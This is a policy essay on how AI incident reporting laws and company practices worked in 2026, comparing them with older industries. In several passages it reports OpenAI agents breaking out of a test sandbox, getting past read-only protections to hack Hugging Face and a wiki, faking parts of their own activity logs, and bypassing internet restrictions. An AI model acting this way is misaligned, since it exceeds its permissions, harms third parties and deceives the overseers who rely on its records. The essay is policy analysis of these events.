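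European aviation law solves the second problem by separating a quick first report from the later analysis. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests something similar for AI, with a simple notice first if a full report would interfere with containing the incident. A government that prefers the analysis can ignore the first report.

The weak point in Lehane's promise is that the duty begins when the company becomes "confident", which lets the company choose when it begins. New York's rule partly shares this weakness. But OpenAI did not ask governments to accept this permanently. Lehane said that governments should set their own deadlines and that OpenAI supported rules through legislation or regulation.

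### Which of these reports did a law require?

State law may not have required any of the laboratories' 2026 reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

In July, Arnold and Llerena reached a more cautious answer than Snow. They ruled out the three clauses that require harm, but thought the incident might meet one or two of the three parts of the fourth clause, which covers deceiving the developer. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. The law's exception for tests covers only evaluations meant to elicit the deception itself, and this test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception probably did not apply.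 KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it reports that the law expressly excludes OpenAI's evaluation.

Some of the missing evidence emerged after Snow had spoken. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the argument for deception considerably stronger than it was on 10 August. The remaining obstacle is showing that the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". A regulator could cite OpenAI's own description of the attack as a "warning shot". But the break-in injured nobody and did limited damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and Snow's office may simply have read the statute as written.

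Outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports companies have filed in California. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Two weeks later OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

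Only one filing with an authority has become public, and it was made in Europe. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but its spokesman declined to say when. The date matters because a report in August would have come before OpenAI was under pressure to disclose the incident, while one on 5 September would have come after it was in the news.

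OpenAI may not have owed the Commission this report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that the wiki incident hardly fits the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and serious harm to property is hard to see on an abandoned website. It is also difficult to argue that the agents' behaviour was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, although the Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* describes agents that had permission only to read the site and got around its protections to write on it.

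Hennis suggests that a company might report anyway because the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes filing one less risky. OpenAI also had a new reason to be careful, because the Commission had gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August and by 1 September had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. If this is why OpenAI reported, it is evidence that a regulator that can impose large fines and ask broad questions gets reports even where its definitions are unclear. The evidence is weak, since it comes from a single filing whose date is unknown.

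### The missing risk tiers

SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and the case against OpenAI on this requirement is more straightforward. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. In May OpenAI published a framework under which it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing tiers with any of them. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

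OpenAI answered that it was "confident" that it complied. It had evaluated the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older document includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI might still have assigned the tiers internally, and the dispute would then be about what it had to publish. That defence would be weaker against SB 53's separate duty to publish a summary of risk assessments.

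If the Midas Project is right about all three releases, the maximum fine is $3 million, or 1.5% of the $200 million that a delay cost in the earlier example. An outside group could make this allegation only because the framework and the documents released with each model are public. Nobody could check in the same way whether OpenAI had failed to send the state a confidential incident report.

### California goes to court without SB 53

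California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena about its cybersecurity incidents more generally (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

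Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The grounds are public nuisance and a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He did not need to show that OpenAI had failed to report a critical safety incident. That would have been awkward, because the state's own emergency office had said that the main incident was not one. His office also complained that the scope of the problem was still unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

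*Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges at least 80 cyber incidents besides Hugging Face. According to Inc. Russia, the complaint also says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, and that most of these cases had never become public. If so, the incidents in the table are a small part of the total, and the public learned mainly about those with a well-known victim or a determined investigator.

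No court has tested these allegations, and the 80 "incidents" may include many trivial ones. OpenAI's policy is to let an affected organisation decide whether it wants its name published, so some of the silence may be the victims' choice. The company replied that it had acted thoroughly and transparently, and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem common to all the major laboratories (tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*). That complaint has some force, because a company that searches its old logs and notifies dozens of victims gives prosecutors a list of incidents they would not have for a rival that never searched. Bonta could reply that he is suing over unsafe testing and not over candour, but other laboratories may still conclude that a thorough review is legally risky.

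At the end of November, governments still left companies to decide how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

### When the laboratories stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped work several times, although no law told them to. Their own managers made each of these decisions.

| Action | What outsiders could check | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses a pre-release model that had left its test environment (disclosed in July) | OpenAI's word | Some delay to one model |
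| OpenAI deactivates the research model most involved in the Hugging Face attack (July) | OpenAI's word | Lost research, but no lost sales, since OpenAI never planned to release it |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run until 28 August | OpenAI's word | Two weeks or more of progress on its newest models |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks (August) | Anthropic's word | Slower training, and fewer tests |
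| OpenAI pauses training and most other use of its most capable models with tools (September) | OpenAI's word | Potentially large, depending on the length |
| OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | That the model is not on sale, but not why | The sales of a flagship product |

OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety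 tests* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

These decisions are evidence against the view that a laboratory will never stop when stopping is expensive. A two-week pause in training delays a company that badly wants the time, and shelving a finished model sets it back further. OpenAI also said in July that its new security controls came "at the cost of research velocity". But the companies published little that would help anyone estimate how much the pauses cost them. Since they could go on selling their existing models, the pauses probably cost them much less than withdrawing one would have.

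People outside the companies also could not confirm that the pauses happened as described. They can't see whether a training run has stopped, as they can when a robotaxi is taken off the road. METR and Redwood's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, before any of the pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since agreed to let several outside groups study its internal systems, but it keeps the right to withhold some material. Staff on the paused projects would have known if work had quietly continued.

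The decision on 27 June may be better evidence of whether developers will stop work than the later pauses are. The staff on call that day saw an alert during an evaluation and let the evaluation continue, when there was no public attention and no victim. All the pauses by both companies in August and September came after the Hugging Face attack had made news around the world.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to make the decision instead. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that he requested a temporary injunction to keep OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight.

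Before any of this happened, Anthropic had loosened its promise to stop work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety document, used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic also made this decision alone, but anyone can verify the change by comparing the two versions. The company drew some criticism but avoided an obligation that might have been very expensive.

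OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to an index cited by KQED and produced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Anthropic is at least candid about commercial pressure in its policy's new condition. A company that pauses alone may simply hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a developer in a close race will seldom have a significant lead, so the condition releases it from the promise just when the pressure is greatest.

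Anthropic paused some work six months later without the old pledge, which suggests that a pause doesn't require a written pledge. The pledge would have mattered if the company had not wanted to stop, because California could have enforced it as long as it was in the company's published framework.

### Beyond the law, or behind the news

The laboratories' defenders have a good deal of evidence. OpenAI named itself as the attacker within a day of finding out, while Hugging Face and the police still did not know who was responsible. It told Australia about a breach that the Australians had missed for almost three months. It published six embarrassing cases that it could have kept to itself, and both it and Anthropic stopped work that they could lawfully have continued. Anthropic had also disclosed, apparently without outside pressure, an April test in which its Mythos model went further than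 a researcher had asked. DuPont and Southern Water did little that compares with this.

The order of events reflects less well on the laboratories. Hugging Face published first, and OpenAI's admission followed. OpenAI searched its old logs and found the Medicare breach only after that admission. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission, and Meta made its disclosure in August. OpenAI promised a disclosure policy the day after the researchers exposed the wiki. When it sent its email six days after that exposure, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days. The timing may be a coincidence, but one would expect a company that reports as soon as it is confident to have sent the email sooner.

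Each reading explains some cases better than the other. The wiki case supports the critics, because OpenAI knew and said nothing until outsiders published. The six small cases support the defenders. Hugging Face, the best-known case, doesn't much favour either reading, because by the formula for when reporting benefits a company, an honest company and a merely prudent one would both have confessed on 21 July. The victim had a record of about 17,600 of the attacker's actions and had gone to the police, so OpenAI faced a fair chance of exposure and would have looked far worse if others had traced the attack to it.

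The record suggests that outside exposure prompted most of the disclosure in 2026, and that the companies then went further than the exposure had forced them to. It is harder to say whether they will do so again once public attention has faded. OpenAI had little to lose from candour in September because attorneys general and reporters were already looking through its past. The same report might do much more harm to a company under less scrutiny.

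The record also covers only the companies that reported something. KQED warned in July that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI did not mean they had nothing to disclose, and Meta disclosed an incident within weeks.

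## Which designs made reports dependable

The AI companies' record in 2026 has a good deal in common with the older cases.

| Case | What should have prompted a report | Who noticed, and how the authority learned | Delay | Sanction against stake | Did work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dakota Access, 2016 | Discovery of stone cairns | A monitor on the project; the commission's own inspector told the commission | 8 days | No fine, on a $3.8 billion pipeline | Only around the cairns |
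| Juukan Gorge, 2014–2020 | Nothing, because the law required no report | Archaeologists working for Rio Tinto, which says it told some agencies | No deadline | No fine, against ore worth at least A$135 million | No |
| DuPont, from 1981 | Blood tests showing that PFOA reaches unborn babies | DuPont; a lawyer suing it told the EPA | Almost 20 years | $16.5 million, against profits of about $1 billion a year | No |
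| Southern Water, 2010–2017 | Treated water likely to fail its test | Company staff; the Environment Agency investigated | Up to six years | £37.7 million, plus repayment of avoided penalties | No |
| EcoHealth, 2018 | A virus growing over ten times as well as its parent | The Wuhan laboratory; EcoHealth told NIH | Disputed: none, or about three years | Five years without new federal funding, its main income | No |
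| Clinical trials, 2019 | A fixed due date | Anyone who checked the public register | 23% of results late, 36% missing | No fines, out of a possible $4 billion | No duty to stop |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2017 | A cockpit alert that did not work | Boeing, which told the FAA after a crash | About 15 months | Two fines of $243.6 million over other MAX software, each equal to Boeing's saving | Only after a second crash |
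| Cruise, 2023 | A serious crash | Cruise; NHTSA saw the dragging on video | Under a day, but 31 more days to mention the dragging | $2.1 million, on an investment of over $10 billion | Yes, after 22 days, when the state suspended its permits |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Probably no legal duty | Hugging Face, which told law enforcement | 24 days from OpenAI's June alert to its admission | No fine so far; a state lawsuit is pending | Later, by OpenAI's own choice |
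| Pilots reporting to NASA | A mistake or a hazard | The pilot | Up to 10 days to qualify for leniency | Penalty usually waived; the form takes half an hour | No need |

In most of the failures, someone working for the firm knew about the problem before the authority did, so detection, the first of the five steps, was rarely the weak step. The authority often learned about it from someone with separate evidence, such as an inspector, an opposing lawyer or a victim. Fines were small compared with what the firm had at stake. Outsiders stopped the work only where the firm needed their permission to operate, as Cruise and the airlines flying the MAX did.

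The companies' motives varied more. Dakota Access, the pipeline builder, probably overlooked a step, while Ofwat found that Southern Water had deliberately misreported. A reminder might have been enough for Dakota Access, but it would not have stopped the use of tankers at Southern Water's sewage works.

These cases also over-represent scandals. In a hypothetical industry with 1,000 reportable findings, firms report 900 and hide 100, and outsiders discover ten of the hidden ones. Those ten make the news and make dishonesty look common, even though the regulator's files, which contain 900 honest reports, show no sign of it. The routine reports and the 90 undiscovered concealments don't become case studies. The figures for drugs and devices only partly correct this, because they leave out whatever nobody filed.

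### Finding out without the firm

Public databases of AI incidents do not yet help regulators much in detecting problems independently of developers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the AI Incident Database, which held 657 incidents in May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of them, and newspapers were the main sources. Reporters can notice a chatbot's mistakes in public, but they can't see what a model did during a test.

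Independent researchers could find more dangers if companies let them test models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, notes that AI companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. Researchers who break the terms risk losing their accounts or being sued. The report recommends a safe harbour, a legal protection like the one for people who test computer security in good faith. A safe harbour would also weaken strategic ignorance, because a company that avoids a test could not stop others from running it. But outsiders can usually test only released models.

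### Fines that the neighbours notice

One fine can change the behaviour of many firms. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills measured two common pollutants in their own wastewater and reported the results every month. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the whole state fell by about two thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra fine reduced violations much more than an extra inspection.

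These figures come from the mills' own reports. If fines led mills to hide violations rather than prevent them, the true effect was smaller. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, as one would expect if they cheated at other times, and found no significant difference. But inspectors had to discuss each visit with managers beforehand, so a mill could have cut its pollution for the visit.

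The mills had a strong reason to report honestly. The company paid the fine for pollution, but an employee who deliberately falsified a report could go to prison. An AI law could do the same by holding individuals liable for concealment and punishing it more severely than the incident itself.

There are so few frontier developers that all of them would hear about a fine on one. But a $1 million fine would only show them how little it costs to stay silent. A fine based on turnover, as in Europe, would be harder to ignore, and a regulator can calculate it without proving what the company gained.

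### Leniency, neutral recipients and quick answers

Leniency doesn't always get companies to report. DuPont, for example, stayed silent during the EPA's amnesty. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries and found that few try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. A government that wants to do both may therefore need two systems.

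A voluntary system needs more than a neutral recipient to work. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the pilots' programme and also had NASA receive the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute aviation's success partly to the industry's early involvement in the design, and point out that another of the FAA's voluntary programmes relies on labour unions, which AI companies almost entirely lack. A confidential channel for AI engineers would be cheap and might reveal useful near misses, but the railways' experience is a reason not to substitute it for a legal duty.

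Flanders can compensate builders for delay, but compensating AI developers would cost too much. A faster decision would have some of the same effect. If waiting costs a developer $5 million a day, a 40-day delay costs $200 million, and a regulator that must answer within ten days reduces the loss to $50 million. With an expected fine of $120 million, reporting would then pay if the chance of discovery were above about 29%, down from 62.5%. The state would need experts on call, and a report nobody has read must not be approved automatically when the deadline passes.

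Regulators could also reward testing with faster decisions on release. This would be safer than the reward the California report suggests, which is to exempt a developer from some mandatory reporting if it tests thoroughly before release and publishes a summary. The exemption would give companies a reason to test, but the state might then not hear about dangers the tests had missed.

Under this design, someone other than the developer would have to clear a model before its release. It is the only design here that directly fixes the fourth step, stopping work, and it would also let the state require a minimum set of tests. It is probably the most burdensome design, because safe models would have to wait along with dangerous ones. A clearance rule also needs enforcement, which North Dakota's lacked.

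### What whistleblowers can add

Employees can reveal findings that no inspector would see. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries.

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower worked for the organisation | At least 90% |
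| Moral motives played a part | At least 87% |
| A grudge played a part | At least 33% |
| The prospect of money played a part | 27% |
| The first report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| The last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The whistleblower unjustly lost a job | 20–30% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |

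The ranges allow for cases with missing information. The whistleblowers' move to outside recipients suggests that internal reports often failed to solve the problem. At least 43% of the whistleblowers had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

All 30 people in the sample spoke up and eventually succeeded, so they are weak evidence about colleagues who kept quiet. Famous cases are also overrepresented, which probably helps explain why only four people sought anonymity. Moral motives may be so common partly because money was rarely on offer, since only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. People who would have spoken up for a reward may have stayed silent without one, and so never entered the sample.

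The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Its programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, although the results are mixed on whether money weakens moral motives. They conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

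A reward set as a share of the fine will be small if the fine is small. At the SEC's rates, California's maximum fine for one violation would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, which is not much for someone who may be giving up a career at a leading AI company. The same share of a $1.2 billion European fine would be $120 million to $360 million. The reward must be smaller than the fine, or an employee and a company could arrange a violation and split the profit.

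Large rewards would also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say only 30 to 50 employees sift them, or roughly 500 to 830 per employee. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little damage if the office rejects them reliably, but it needs enough staff to do so.

Employees of AI companies in California have some legal protection under SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested also protecting people who report conduct that isn't illegal, because releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may not break any law. SB 53 partly addresses this by making a company's published framework binding, but it does not clearly protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator.

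### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The lack of clear protection for talking to evaluators may matter in practice. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that the company had punished them for speaking out or for working with outsiders. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR.

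OpenAI denied that the dismissals of the three safety researchers were related to safety concerns. It said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. The statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not explain the breach. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property.

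Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI had tolerated public criticism from these researchers before, which counts in its favour. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. However, Korbak says the company put nothing in writing, which counts against it.

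The dismissals may discourage other employees, whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would help honest employees and make real leaks easier to identify.

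### Five proposals for AI

| Proposal | Steps it could repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside the company | Detection, recognition and outside checking | Staff time, and the risk of leaks to rivals |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Outside checking | Audit fees |
| Protected logs | Detection and outside checking | Storage, and less privacy for users |
| A reporting clock that starts at suspicion | Recognition and reporting | More reports to write and read |
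| Notice to affected parties | Reporting and outside checking | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits |

None of these would make a company stop work, though an evaluator's warning could make it harder to continue.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic went first, and by mid-October six METR employees had office space there, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them.

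The companies reportedly wanted more control at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

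Trade secrets are a difficulty, because a rival could profit from the same details that show whether a model is dangerous. The companies have discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. This would reduce leaks, but few people are qualified, so laboratories would have more trouble finding evaluators. A better compromise might be to let evaluators see the secret material and restrict only what they publish.

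Critics also worry that evaluators will be captured, softening their findings to stay on good terms with the company. Gujarat's auditors did worse than that when factories hired them. METR's record is fairly good evidence against this worry in its own case. In May 2026, it published a review finding that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic still gave METR a desk five months later. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it access to their models.

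Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic directly pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should evaluate it.

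Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators. A public body could appoint and pay them instead, as in the Gujarat experiment. Until then, a law could at least require developers to explain publicly why they ended an evaluator's access.

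The White House accord of September 2026 adds little to this so far. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but CNBC reports that it does not specify who pays, what the auditors may see or to whom they report. It is also voluntary, and a company could meet it with a friendly auditor and a narrow assignment. A public promise does give journalists and investors something to check, but agreed minimum requirements for access and publication would give them much more.

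### Logs that nobody can rewrite

An outside check depends on records, and in the Hugging Face attack the agents faked parts of their own records. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what investigators need after an attack on an AI agent: the agent's messages and written reasoning, the tools it used, everything it read from or wrote to its memory, and who had authorised it to act. They recommend keeping the full context in a tamper-proof form. Much of the same record would also help when the agent is the attacker.

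The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for high-risk systems for at least six months, which may be too short. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident from the previous October, and a company that deletes its logs after six months might have no record of such an incident.

Companies may object that complete logs expose trade secrets and users' private data, and give plaintiffs evidence. Wei and Heim warn that firms that fear lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records on purpose. A law can deal with part of this by requiring a company to store complete logs but letting it keep them sealed and give the regulator only the portion that concerns an incident. A fixed list of what to record would also prevent a company from choosing to record less.

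### Starting the clock at suspicion

For serious AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest reporting in two stages, as in European aviation, with a brief notice first and the findings later. If the deadline for the first notice ran from the first reasonable suspicion of an incident, lawyers could no longer delay the notice by debating whether the event met the definition.

The obvious objection is that trivial reports would overwhelm officials. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that do harm. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advised starting with a narrow definition and widening it as reports come in. California started with a narrow definition, which in its first year excluded the Hugging Face attack, so following that advice now seems to mean widening it.

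The volume of reports would also be manageable with so few developers. If ten of them each sent two short notices a week, an official who spent an hour on each notice would need about 1,040 hours a year, well under a full-time job. Investigating the serious ones would take much longer, but the state would presumably want to do that anyway.

A reporting rule with a deadline that starts early still needs a good definition of what must be reported. Some American states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies did not report such thefts even when the key was stolen too. Wei and Heim cite a finding that consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

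### Telling the people affected

A duty to notify affected parties could set a deadline in hours and require the company to keep trying until a responsible person confirms receipt. That would rule out a late email to a public inbox, like the one OpenAI sent to Australia. The affected party could then repair its systems and check the company's account against its own records, which would give the authority a second source of evidence.

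The main objection is again secrecy, which applies to publication but not to a private notice to the victim. Companies may also fear that each notice will become evidence in a lawsuit, as OpenAI's notices to dozens of organisations have in California. A law could reduce that fear by lowering penalties for companies that notify victims promptly, while still letting victims claim compensation for actual damage.

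### Would developers move abroad?

Strict rules can push business elsewhere. Shimshack and Ward cite earlier research finding that American firms placed a smaller share of their production in states with stricter environmental regulation. AI developers might move more easily than paper mills, which need a nearby supply of wood.

But a government can apply its rules to any model sold in its market, wherever the company trains it, as the EU does. A developer that moved would then escape the duty only by giving up its customers there. This works better for a large market than a small one, and it does not cover models that a company uses only internally. A threat to leave is also more believable when a rule imposes a long wait for clearance than when it only requires a short notice or a log, so governments have more reason to coordinate on stop-work duties than on reporting.
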